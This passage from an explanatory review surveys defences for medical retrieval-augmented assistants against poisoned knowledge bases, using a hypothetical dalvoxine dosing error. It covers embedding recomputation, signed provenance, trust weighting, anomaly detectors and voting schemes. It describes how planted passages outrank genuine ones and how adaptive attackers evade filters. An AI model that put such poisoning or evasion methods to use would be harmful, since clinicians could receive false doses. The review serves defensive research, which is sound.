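None of these tests used medical questions, but the researchers measured margins in NFCorpus, the nutrition and health collection, and found a median of 3.5–6.3° depending on the model. A minimum cosine of 0.99 would therefore expose more than half of its questions too, though nobody has tried the attacks on that collection.

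#### Recomputing the embeddings

The simplest remedy is to ignore the publisher's embeddings and compute new ones for the search. With the smaller model, MiniLM, the Raspberry Pi re-embedded the whole Wikipedia collection in 73 seconds. A laptop's graphics processor re-embedded the larger collection of 57,638 finance documents in 106 seconds. At that speed, the 23.9 million abstracts in PubMed would take roughly 12 hours. The larger model, BGE-M3, would need nearly four weeks on the same laptop, but a hospital or vendor would have faster machines.

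For compressed databases, the verifier recomputes each embedding, compresses it and compares the resulting code with the stored one. Compression helps because its coarse rounding usually removes tiny differences between computers. If a value is very close to the border between two codes, the verifier accepts either, then overwrites the stored code with its own so that an attacker can't exploit the choice. This method caught all 60 altered codes and accepted every unaltered embedding in the samples from three kinds of computer. Overwriting every code without comparing would protect the search equally well but wouldn't reveal tampering.

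The method relies on a trustworthy copy of the compression table and on each code having the right text attached. It also covers only the embeddings. The researchers did not test other structures that many large databases add, such as links between neighbouring entries.

#### VectorPin

Wanger's scheme, VectorPin, signs each embedding separately. Wanger designed it after showing that an insider can smuggle confidential data out of an organisation by hiding it in stored embeddings, but the scheme also applies to poisoning. The signed record contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the embedding, the name of the embedding model and the time. When a check fails, the software reports whether the cause is a mismatched embedding, text or model, or an invalid signature.

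VectorPin detects any change to an embedding after signing, however small, without recomputing it. But it accepts anything signed with the key. According to Wanger, it won't catch a stolen key, a malicious embedding signed on arrival, or a source altered before embedding. Recomputation catches the malicious embedding, so the two methods complement each other. Neither helps when the source text is false.

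VectorPin is also still alpha software, according to its documentation. Its connectors for the databases Chroma, Pinecone and Qdrant are at the same stage, and its package page lists connectors for pgvector and FAISS as planned. In May 2026, Wanger found no built-in check of stored embeddings in any of seven widely used vector databases and libraries, including these five.

### What the large vendors offer

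Many developers build assistants on a large vendor's platform and can use only its provenance features. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four return citations with retrieved material, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the collections it searches. The model generates the citations, and nothing binds them to a fixed copy of the source. If someone changed the dalvoxine guideline after the assistant had answered, the citation would lead to the new text with no sign of the change.

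Ansari classes the logging of sources and citations as ready for use because all four vendors sell it, but did not find it adequate against any of twelve kinds of adversary, which combined four roles with three levels of skill and resources. The logging gave partial protection against four and inadequate protection against two, and the other six did not apply. These are one researcher's judgements from public documents. The review did not cover finished clinical products such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, whose makers may keep better internal records than they describe.

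A hospital that builds on one of these platforms can still keep its own manifest of hashes and check retrieved passages against it, but it would have to write and maintain the software to do this.

### The dalvoxine case

Suppose a hospital does all of this. It keeps a full provenance record for each passage, signs a manifest, recomputes the embeddings and logs every answer. The scheme would then handle a wrong dalvoxine limit as follows:

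| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes 40 mg to 80 mg in the stored guideline | Stopped, because the hash no longer matches |
| An intruder adds a false page directly to the vector store | Stopped, because the page is not in the signed manifest |
| An intruder gives a harmless passage a misleading embedding | Stopped by recomputation |
| A technician restores last year's collection from a backup | Stopped by the version number |
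| The old edition remains in the current collection | Stopped only if someone has marked it as replaced and the search excludes such passages |
| A reviewer mistakes the attacker's page for a real guideline and approves it | Gets through |
| An employee with the signing key adds a false limit | Gets through |
| The committee misprints the limit | Gets through |
| The model ignores the passage and gives 80 mg from its training | Gets through |

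Cryptography is good at stopping people from tampering with the collection after approval, but it does nothing about mistakes made at or before approval. A forgotten old edition still has a genuine publisher, an intact hash and a valid signature. To stop it, someone has to check the committee's website every few months and update one field in the record.

The log is also useful when an error gets through. When a pharmacist notices the false limit, the hospital can search the log for that passage's identifier, list every answer that used it and warn the doctors who received them. The ingestion history shows who or what added the passage, so the maintainers can recheck everything else that was added the same way.

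## Deciding which sources deserve trust

An authentic source can still be weak, retracted or, like the old dalvoxine guideline, out of date, so maintainers also have to decide how much to trust each one. They can keep a list of approved sources, check registries for retractions and new versions, grade evidence by study design, or score sources on their past performance.

### Approved lists

An approved list names the publishers, collections or individual documents that may enter the knowledge base. The loading software compares each new document with the list and rejects anything that isn't on it. This takes little effort, is easy to explain to clinicians, and stops an attacker's web page without anyone having to judge the content. The list would have kept out the blog posts about bixonimania and, if it excluded preprint servers, the two preprints.

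A list of approved publishers lets in everything they publish. A hospital that approved peer-reviewed journals would have loaded the Cureus article that presented bixonimania as real, and one that approved the dalvoxine committee would have loaded both editions of its guideline. A list of individual documents avoids loading both editions, because a maintainer can replace the old one with the new one. A maintainer can do this for a few hundred guidelines but not for 24 million abstracts.

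### Retraction and version checks

For a large collection, software can automatically check each paper for a retraction notice. Most scholarly publishers register a permanent identifier (DOI) for each paper with Crossref, a non-profit organisation. When a journal retracts a paper, the publisher can also register the retraction notice and link it to the paper's DOI. Publishers don't always do this, so the staff of Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, compiled their own database. Crossref acquired it in 2023 and made it free to use.

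To use these records, a developer looks up each paper's DOI before loading the paper and stores the DOI with every passage. The software must repeat the lookup regularly, since most retractions come long after publication. When it finds a retraction, it removes or marks every passage from that paper. Removal is safer, but a marked passage lets the assistant explain the retraction to a doctor who asks about the paper. The mark should be in the text that the model reads, since the models in Thelwall's study rarely recognised a retraction without one.

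Retracted papers are common in bulk copies of the literature. A retraction lookup catches most of them, but it can't catch a bad paper before the journal acts. Cureus took about 16 months to retract one article, and a lookup during that time would have found no problem. A review that relied on a retracted trial also passes the lookup, because the review itself hasn't been retracted. Software can use reference lists to find such reviews, but a person then has to judge whether the conclusions still hold.

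Guidelines are harder to check without such a registry, and many have no DOI. A hospital could have software revisit each committee's web page and compare its hash with the previous one. If the page had changed, a pharmacist would read it and update the status of the stored edition. Many changes would be trivial, such as a new logo, so the pharmacist would read some pages unnecessarily. But the check would catch the new dalvoxine limit within days if the committee announced it on that page.

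### Grading by study design

Medical researchers have long ranked evidence by how well a study's design protects against error. Systematic reviews of randomised trials usually rank highest, followed by single randomised trials, studies that observe groups of patients without assigning treatment, reports of individual cases, and expert opinion. Randomised trials rank above observational studies because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are unlikely to differ much in other ways. The GRADE rating system starts from the study design and then adjusts the rating, for example when a trial was badly run or its results are imprecise.

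#### How retrieval systems use the hierarchy

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, built a medical assistant that uses a hierarchy of nine levels. The system first ranks documents by relevance and then scores the best of them again:

score = (10 − level) × type match × (1 + α × usefulness)

Level 1 is the strongest evidence. "Type match" measures whether the document's type suits the question, "usefulness" measures how much the document helps a small model predict the answer, and α sets the weight of usefulness. All else being equal, a level 1 document scores nine times as high as a level 9 document. When two documents contradict each other, the system discards the one with the lower grade.

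Adding this reranker to ordinary retrieval raised average accuracy on five medical question sets from 48.4% to 56.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.6% to 75.1% for the 70B version. The test covers the whole reranker, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hierarchy. The question sets also weren't designed to test resistance to planted documents.

The rule for contradictions could do harm in a case like dalvoxine. The committee halved the limit after reports of harm, and such reports rank low in any hierarchy. Before the committee acted, a system with this rule could have discarded them because they contradicted stronger evidence. After the change, the hierarchy wouldn't help the system choose between the old and new editions, because both are guidelines and would get the same grade.

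*Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's other system, which uses the hierarchy in training. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigns each retrieved document one of six levels, and the assistant earns a reward equal to the average of (7 − level). Documents at levels 1, 2 and 6 would earn (6 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 4 points. A second reward depends on how much of the assistant's reasoning draws on retrieved material. Together, the rewards train the assistant to write search queries that find strong evidence and to use what it finds.

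A source's evidence level is easier to fake if a language model assigns it, because an attacker can call a page a systematic review. PubMed labels many papers by study type, and a developer can store that label instead.

#### Can a model judge the strength of evidence?

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to state which of four evidence grades each of a set of short clinical claims had, and trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing the text. The classifier was right for 47% of the claims in the typical model. The models' stated grades were right for only 22%, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Six models gave no usable grades when asked without examples.

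The 47% accuracy is slightly lower than the 48.5% a program would have scored by always answering "low", the grade of almost half the test claims. A fairer measure is how well each method separates the grades, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A classifier trained on the internal activations scored 71.8, so the activations contain some information about the grade. But a classifier that only counted words and letter patterns in the claim scored 78.9, and adding the activations lowered its score. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the internal classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52 because it had mostly learned the vocabulary that goes with each grade.

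The models also had a difficult task. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automatic database of trial reports, and their grades depended on how each trial's estimated quality compared with that of the others, which is hard to tell from a one-sentence claim. The result therefore doesn't show that models would misjudge a full paper, but it is still a good reason to store a grade from the guideline or a human reviewer with each passage rather than rely on the assistant's own statement that the evidence is strong.

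#### Medical reversals

A high grade doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical reversals, which are standard practices that a later randomised trial overturned. In one well-known reversal, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack until a trial in the late 1980s found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

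The study treats nearly all 395 practices as highly graded claims that turned out to be false. This probably overstates the quality of the original evidence, because a practice can become standard without good trials. The heart drugs, for instance, were known to steady the heartbeat, but nobody had shown that they saved lives. Even so, some well-supported advice turns out to be wrong. In a subset of the data where grade and truth were unrelated by design, the internal signal for evidence strength predicted truth no better than chance. A grade describes the evidence available on a particular date, so a knowledge base should store the date with the grade and check for newer versions.

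### Tiers for guideline facts

Software can also introduce errors when it turns a good guideline into short facts for the knowledge base. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, a different team from the one behind Confundo, built a system that grades each extracted fact. Working with Chinese diabetes guidelines, they had three language models extract facts such as "patients with high uric acid should use diuretics with caution". The system scores each fact as follows:

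quality = 0.3 × form + 0.7 × support

support = 0.3 × agreement between models + 0.2 × frequency in the guidelines + 0.5 × human review

"Form" measures whether the fact fits the expected pattern, for example whether a drug is where a drug should be. Facts that score at least 0.85 are "core", those from 0.70 up to 0.85 are "extended", and the rest are "exploratory". The assistant is instructed to answer mainly from core facts, use extended facts as support, and mark exploratory facts as needing verification. Under a stricter rule for dosages, contraindications and adverse reactions, it should prefer core facts and use exploratory ones only as references. The model can fail to follow this rule, since it is an instruction.

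A fact that no human has reviewed gets half marks for review, which limits its total score to 0.825, just below the core tier. But if nobody has reviewed any fact in a batch, the software drops the review component and gives its weight to the others. For the 2024 edition of the main guideline, agreement between models was the only measure of support left. Any reasonably well-formed fact that all three models had extracted could therefore become core without human review. Experts who checked 1,888 facts from that edition found 859 wrong, and all three models had agreed on 82 of the wrong ones. In another 57, the models had dropped a condition, such as a restriction to certain patients, which could make a dose meant for one group appear to apply to everyone.

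Hu and colleagues tested the system on 301 questions whose answers were in the extracted facts. The share of answers that left out the needed fact fell from 16.3% without retrieval to 5.3% with the full system, and the share that contradicted the guidelines fell from 16.3% to 2.7%. Most of that improvement came from retrieval itself. Ranking by quality reduced omissions from 8.3% to 5.0%. The tiered instructions then reduced contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The team did not report a separate test of the stricter rule for dosages. The same model helped extract the facts, wrote the answers and graded the results. Two diabetes specialists, who didn't know which system had written each answer, also preferred the full system to no retrieval, rating it 4.68 out of 5 compared with 4.21.

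The tiers measure how reliably the software copied a fact, not how good the medical evidence is. If reviewers confirmed that the old dalvoxine guideline gives 80 mg, that fact could be in the core tier.

### Scores from past performance and expert votes

An assistant that searches many independent sources can learn which ones to trust from the answers they lead to. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a system, dRAG, which they describe in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*. After each answer, the software estimates how much each retrieved document contributed. If the answer was correct, as judged by a user or against a list of known answers, the software adds that amount to the source's reliability score. Otherwise, it subtracts it.

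The researchers simulated six sources, ranging from clean to completely corrupted, and asked general-knowledge questions. When all six held the same documents in different states of corruption, using reliability scores raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 30.6% to 42.7%, close to the 44.2% it reached with clean sources. When each source held different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%, because the most reliable source often lacked the answer. A hospital's sources are more like the second case, since a drug database can't replace a surgical protocol. Relying too heavily on the scores also hurt accuracy, which was about 34% when reliability alone decided the final order of the documents.

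*TrustRAG* has experts score individual documents before anyone asks a question. Each registered expert submits a secret score with a cryptographic proof that the score is within the allowed range and that the expert hasn't already scored that document. Several computers add up the scores without seeing any single one, which makes it harder to bribe or pressure an expert. The document's trust value is the total divided by the highest possible total. If five experts give a guideline 9, 8, 9, 10 and 9 out of 10, its trust value is 45/50, or 0.9.

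Both systems record scores on a blockchain, but for different purposes:

| | dRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A whole source | A single document |
| Who decides | Users, or a list of known answers | Registered experts |
| When | After each answer | Before retrieval |
| What the ledger protects | The history of each source's score | The document's fingerprint, the votes and the total |
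| What can still go wrong | False or mistaken feedback | Experts who collude or judge badly |

In dRAG, the ledger prevents an administrator from secretly favouring a source. But the assistant's operator calculates the new scores, and the program on the blockchain checks only the sources' signatures, not the calculation. Anyone can audit the log later, though by then the scores may already have influenced many answers. *TrustRAG* states that a high score shows the experts' endorsement, not the truth.

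Learned scores seem poorly suited to rare, dangerous errors. A doctor who asks for the maximum dose of dalvoxine usually doesn't know the answer, so they may well rate a wrong answer of "80 mg" as helpful. A committee with hundreds of good guidelines would keep a high score despite one outdated page. Expert votes would work better here, provided experts vote again when a new edition appears.

### How much weight should trust carry?

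Once a passage has a trust value, the retriever can combine it with similarity. In the simplest formula, w is the share of the weight that trust carries:

score = (1 − w) × similarity + w × trust

Take the planted and genuine passages from the earlier toy example, with similarities of 0.89 and 0.60. Suppose the planted passage has a trust value of 0.2 and the genuine one 0.9. The genuine passage ranks higher if

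(1 − w) × 0.60 + w × 0.9 > (1 − w) × 0.89 + w × 0.2

0.7w > 0.29(1 − w)

w > 0.29 / 0.99 ≈ 0.29

| Weight of trust | Planted passage | Genuine passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | 0.600 |
| 20% | 0.752 | 0.660 |
| 30% | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| 50% | 0.545 | 0.750 |

Trust must therefore have at least about 29% of the weight. With less, the planted passage still ranks first, and the hospital may wrongly believe that its trust values are protecting it. But the formula would treat a correct local protocol with a trust value of 0.2 the same way, so a less relevant passage from a trusted publisher could outrank it.

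#### A test on agent memory

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how false memories affect an AI agent that answers questions from stored conversations, using a product that Karunanidhi's company develops. Adding 360 plainly worded false memories, about 1.2% of the total, reduced the agent's accuracy on 120 questions from 85% to 30%. The product gives each memory a trust value based on the route by which it arrived. The false memories came through an untrusted route and had a value of 0, while the genuine conversations had a value of 0.7.

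At the default settings, similarity had a weight of 0.60 and trust 0.15. (Other factors made up the rest.) Trust could therefore make up for a similarity gap of at most

0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

The false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32 in similarity. The defence did almost nothing, as expected from the calculation, and accuracy was 31.7%. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, so that trust could make up for a similarity gap of 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%.

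In that test, every untrusted memory was false, so the trust value gave away the answer. Two further tests removed this advantage:

| What was untrusted | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories and many harmless ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine memories that contained the answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the first of these tests, the defence worked even though about 94% of the untrusted material was harmless. But none of the harmless memories contained an answer, so the agent lost nothing useful when the ranking excluded them, and it benefited from having less irrelevant text. Karunanidhi therefore treats 70% as an upper limit. In the second test, the ranking excluded every memory that contained the answer. The agent usually replied that it didn't know, which is safer than giving a wrong dose but makes the memory useless.

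Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well in this kind of formula, because any weight that stops a determined attacker also shuts out all untrusted material. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, since the study tested only two weights, one embedding model and no clinical material. Karunanidhi proposes instead to limit how many retrieved passages can come from untrusted sources. An assistant might reserve eight of ten places for trusted passages and leave two for untrusted ones, so that a local protocol could still appear. However, a planted page could also take one of those two places, and nobody has tested the idea yet.

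### The cost of strict lists

An approved list is the extreme case, since nothing outside it can be retrieved. By Karunanidhi's reasoning, if 10% of the useful evidence comes from excluded sources, the assistant can't answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. Patients with rare diseases would probably be affected most, because case reports may be the only evidence on their conditions. Stricter filtering doesn't necessarily improve accuracy much, either. Hu and colleagues found that a strict filter kept about 3,200 correct facts, while their grading by form kept about 6,300. The share of kept facts that were correct was almost the same, at 49% for the filter and 48% for grading.

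Approval also takes time. The formula in *TrustRAG* limits a new guideline's trust value to 0.4 when only two of five experts have scored it, even if both gave it full marks. The old dalvoxine edition, with all five votes, could stay at 0.9. A committee could keep the old edition from outranking its replacement by lowering the old edition's value as soon as the new one appears.

Lists also favour established publishers, even though one of their journals printed the plagiarised April Fools' joke. A small hospital's careful protocol might not qualify. A list restricted to large English-language publishers could leave a clinic in another country with advice about drugs it can't obtain.

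A strict list of approved sources makes the most sense for questions where one authority sets the answer, such as a maximum dose. Even then, a hospital might want to include official safety warnings separately and label them as newer than the guideline. In the months before the committee halved the dalvoxine limit, an assistant restricted to the approved guideline would have given 80 mg as the maximum without mentioning the reports of harm.

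## Detecting and containing poisoned passages when a question is asked

An approved list can still admit a false page, and a trust score can still rank one first. The assistant has one more chance to stop a false page after the doctor asks about dalvoxine and before it answers. It can try to detect suspect passages and remove them before the model reads them. It can also contain poisoned passages by limiting how much any one passage can change the answer, even if nobody has noticed that the passage is false.

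Researchers have worked on this stage far more than on protecting the knowledge base. Xu and colleagues counted 12 works mainly about securing retrieval, 21 mainly about handling passages after retrieval, and four about the integrity of the knowledge base.

### Distance from clean documents

A detector needs a measurable difference between planted and genuine passages. The lengths of their embedding vectors often don't differ, so Xian and colleagues measured how far each embedding is from a set of known clean documents, and scaled that distance by how much the clean documents vary.

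A toy example with embeddings of two numbers shows why the scaling matters. Suppose the clean documents are centred on (0, 0). They vary a lot in the first number, with a standard deviation of 4, and little in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. A genuine passage at (4, 0) and a planted one at (0, 4) both have length 4. The scaled distances are very different:

genuine: √((4/4)² + (0/1)²) = 1

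planted: √((0/4)² + (4/1)²) = 4

The genuine passage is an ordinary distance from the centre for its direction, while the planted one is where clean documents almost never are. The full formula, the square of what statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance, does the same for hundreds of numbers:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the passage's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the clean documents, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Because Σ is hard to estimate when embeddings have so many dimensions, the researchers blended it with a matrix that treats all directions alike. As they gave that matrix more weight, the measure came closer to Euclidean distance and detection fell from 99% to 95–98%.

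A planted passage that contains the question has an embedding close to the question's, while the embeddings of genuine passages are usually farther away. Xian and colleagues argue that genuine passages' embeddings are nearly at right angles to the question's. Their measurements roughly support this for Contriever but not for MedCPT, yet the detector worked with both retrievers.

With MedCPT and SPECTER, the detector caught more than 98% of the planted documents, while vector length caught fewer than half. With Contriever, vector length alone caught over 95%, because Contriever's embeddings get longer as texts do and the planted documents differed in length from the genuine ones. The detector also removed more than 95% of the texts from the PoisonedRAG attack.

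The detector also flags genuine passages. The researchers set the cut-off at the score that 95% of the clean documents stay below, so it would flag about 5% of similar genuine passages. In a collection of a million passages with 100 planted ones, it would flag about 98 planted passages and 50,000 genuine ones. Someone would have to review about 500 flagged passages to find each planted one.

The team didn't test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. Xu and colleagues warn that newer planted texts are fluent and resemble the rest of the collection, which weakens any method that looks for unusual items. Most of the filters tested against M3Att's X-rays failed for this reason. The old dalvoxine edition would also pass because it is a genuine guideline.

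### Three layers of filtering

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three filters that look for different things. They sit between the retriever and the model:

1. A second embedding model re-embeds the 50 retrieved passages, and the software sorts them into three groups by similarity. It keeps only the largest group.
2. The software compares the question with the opening of each remaining passage and discards those that largely repeat it.
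3. A language model first answers the question from memory. It then judges, one passage at a time, whether the passage's claim contradicts that answer. The software drops a passage only if the contradiction is strong and nothing in the passage suggests a legitimate update.

The team recommends using the first two layers routinely and the third only when those two disagree. The table shows how the first two performed against PoisonedRAG in tests with five planted texts for each of 100 questions per dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the answers.

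| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, two layers | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Accuracy under attack, two layers | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Accuracy without an attack or defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |

These two layers take about a hundredth of a second. The second provided most of the protection, cutting attack success on Natural Questions to 4% on its own. Munir and colleagues had expected the independent embedding model in the first layer to matter, but they found no clear difference when they replaced it with the retriever's own model. The first layer also needs many passages to sort. When the assistant retrieved only five, attack success was 85–93%.

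#### An attacker who adapts

The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew how TRIS worked, though not its exact settings, and wrote the planted texts to avoid the second layer, which removed almost none of them. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 32% of the time against the first two layers. Switching on the third layer cut the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 34% to 45%.

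The third layer added 16 to 19 seconds per question because the model has to judge many passages separately. A doctor might accept that delay when checking a maximum dose, but not for every question. The third layer can also make an attack more likely to succeed. On HotpotQA, the original attack succeeded 12% of the time with two layers and 31% when the third was added, because the third layer also discarded genuine passages.

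It also depends on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about events after its training, the model declined to judge any passage, so it removed none. That is a safe way to fail, but dalvoxine is a harder case because an older model will have learned a limit that is now wrong. The model would keep the current guideline, which contradicts that limit, only if it identified the guideline as a legitimate update. It could keep a planted page that poses as an update for the same reason.

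Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who know the second embedding model or the exact thresholds. They also withdrew their claim to outperform the strongest competing methods after tuning those methods fairly.

In its published tests, *GuardRAG* (2026), a newer filter, removed at least 95% of planted documents on average and at most 10% of genuine ones.

### The Trust Index

Instead of removing passages, software can score them and warn the user. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an Evaluation Agent that calculates a Trust Index between 0 and 1:

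T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the passages support the answer, C how well they agree with each other, and P how likely they are to be poisoned. P combines five signs, including phrases meant to override instructions, passages that contradict themselves, and passages unlike the others. The agent flags anything that scores below 0.5.

The basic formula gives P too little influence. If F is 0.8, C is 0.7 and P is 0.9, then

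T = 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59

and the context passes even though the agent considers it very likely poisoned. When P is above 0.7, the agent therefore multiplies T by

1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7) / 0.3

which is 0.73 in this example. T falls to 0.43, and the agent flags the context.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B with several kinds of false text on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

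| False text | Poisoned cases flagged |
|---|---|
| An added instruction | 100% |
| An added contradiction | 53% |
| A misleading qualifier | 20% |
| A changed name or number | 0% |

Each test had only about 15 poisoned cases, so the percentages are rough, but there is a clear pattern. The agent recognises text that looks like an attack, and changing 40 mg to 80 mg doesn't make a passage look like one. In a small collection of rules for secure programming, the agent did flag 58% of changed names and values because they contradicted other rules, but only 29% of its warnings were correct. With dalvoxine, a contradiction could appear only if the assistant also retrieved the current guideline.

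On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the agent classified 73% of cases correctly, while trusting everything would have scored 85%. The agent also added almost 15 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

The study measured whether the agent flagged a poisoned context, not whether the model then gave a false answer. The index can't show whether an answer is false either, because F rises when the answer matches its passages. An answer that repeats 80 mg from the planted page therefore gets a high F. Hedging lowers F even in a correct answer, which is a drawback in medicine, where careful answers often need qualifications. With Qwen 3.5, which hedges more than Llama, the agent wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of 85 clean cases.

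### One answer from each passage

Containment starts from the assumption that some false passages will get past any filter. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so a persuasive one can affect how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. The software then combines the answers.

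Suppose the assistant retrieves five passages about dalvoxine, and each genuine one gives the current limit.

| Planted passages | Answers of 40 mg | Answers of 80 mg | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 40 mg |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 80 mg |

A single planted passage controls only one of the five answers, however persuasive it is, but an attacker who plants three controls a majority and wins the vote even if the passages are unpersuasive.

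A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, the same answer may be worded differently, so RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. The model then writes the final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages. Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next word. Both versions put a fixed limit on the influence of any one passage. The keyword version can lose details from longer answers, possibly including a condition such as "only in patients with normal kidney function".

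#### What the guarantee assumes

This limit lets the researchers prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. For a plain vote, they first remove as many of the lowest-ranked genuine passages as the attacker can plant, since planted passages would push those out. They then count the answers from the genuine passages that remain. The winner is safe if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

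With one planted dalvoxine passage, the four genuine answers put 40 mg ahead by 4 votes, so the planted vote can't change the result. With three planted passages, the genuine answers put 40 mg ahead by only 2, which three planted votes can overturn.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the number of planted passages is limited and enough genuine passages contain the answer. Relevant passages without the answer don't help, and Kim and colleagues found that most retrieved passages contained none of the needed facts. If only one of the five dalvoxine passages gave the dose, a single planted passage would tie the vote.

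Xiang and colleagues ran tests with ten passages, one of them planted. With two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, correct answers were guaranteed for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case and succeeded at most 15% of the time. Accuracy without an attack barely changed in most tests, but answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. No answers could be guaranteed correct when half the passages were planted.

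Calculating the guarantee requires knowing the correct answer and having a clean set of passages. A hospital could therefore use it to test an assistant in advance, but not to certify the answer a doctor has just received.

RobustRAG also suits questions that one passage can answer. If the dalvoxine limit is in one passage and the reduction for kidney disease is in another, an answer drawn from either passage alone can't combine them. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several passages, Munir and colleagues got only 5% accuracy from a strict version of the method. A smaller repeat of the test gave 53%, and they couldn't explain the difference. Looser settings gave up to 67%. Their version extracted keywords more crudely than the original.

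#### Votes that count differently

A plain vote counts every copy of a document, so duplicates of the old dalvoxine edition could win it without an attacker.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest group of passages that are consistent with each other, giving more weight to those with a higher search rank or reliability score. It argues that rank is hard for attackers to manipulate. That may be true of a large web search engine, but Xian and colleagues got planted documents into the top two results of medical retrievers most of the time. Scoring passages by their source would be safer, provided the method gave the two editions different scores.

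*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines embeddings of small groups of passages and chooses a point that most of them surround. In a test on MS-MARCO with a small model and a fifth of the passages poisoned, it kept attack success at 1% and accuracy at 68%. The method relies on most of the passages being genuine.

### Choosing between five answers

A vote does not use the model's own knowledge. Med-TrustRouter, the controller that Zhang, Zeng and Xin developed alongside the Med-Adv benchmark, decides for each question whether to rely on that knowledge or on the evidence.

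1. **Five candidate answers.** The model answers from memory, and then again using the retrieved passage. It answers a third time after reviewing a chain of reasoning, if one came with the question. A different model checks the answer from memory without seeing the passage. For the fifth candidate, the model writes down what it remembers and reconciles it with the passage.
2. **An evidence judge.** Another call to the second model assesses the passage without answering the question. It marks the passage as trustworthy, rejected or uncertain, and rates its relevance and sufficiency.
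3. **Estimated gain and uncertainty.** The controller combines the judge's verdict with signals such as which candidates agree. From these, 30 small statistical models estimate each candidate's chance of being right. They learned from earlier questions with known answers, each from a different random sample.
4. **A choice with a default.** The controller keeps the answer from memory unless another candidate is clearly better. If the judge has marked the passage as trustworthy, however, the controller chooses between the two candidates based on outside material, and skips this test.

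The score for each candidate is

score = estimated gain over the answer from memory − 0.25 × uncertainty

where uncertainty is the standard deviation of the 30 estimates. Suppose the answer from memory has an estimated 60% chance of being right and the reconciled answer 72%, a gain of 0.12. If the uncertainty is 0.08, the reconciled answer scores 0.10 and the controller selects it. If the uncertainty is 0.35, the controller keeps the answer from memory, because it accepts no candidate with an uncertainty above 0.30.

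The whole procedure takes about 5.8 model calls per question. The researchers estimate that 1,000 questions cost $6.94, compared with $0.87 when the model answers from memory.

### Resisting poison and using good evidence

Zhang, Zeng and Xin compared the controller with other methods on seven sets of questions. Two sets included false passages, two included false reasoning, and three contained ordinary exam or research questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the answers. The other methods included InstructRAG, which has the model assess the passages critically, and FaithfulRAG, which compares individual facts in the passages with the model's knowledge.

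| Method | False passages (Med-Adv) | Genuine abstracts (PubMedQA) | Average of seven sets | Worst of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 86.4% | 48.1% | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 54.7% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| RobustRAG | 80.9% | 49.8% | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 54.8% | 76.3% | 54.8% |
| FaithfulRAG | 86.6% | 63.1% | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
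| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 70.5% | 78.9% | 69.2% |

The first two columns show the trade-off. PubMedQA questions are about the findings of particular studies, which a model often can't recall from memory. Astute RAG compares the passages with the model's memory, which works when the memory is right, but on these questions it can discard the abstract that contains the answer.

RobustRAG did little better on PubMedQA than the model did from memory, but PubMedQA is a poor test of it. RobustRAG relies on voting, and each question came with only a single passage or chain of reasoning.

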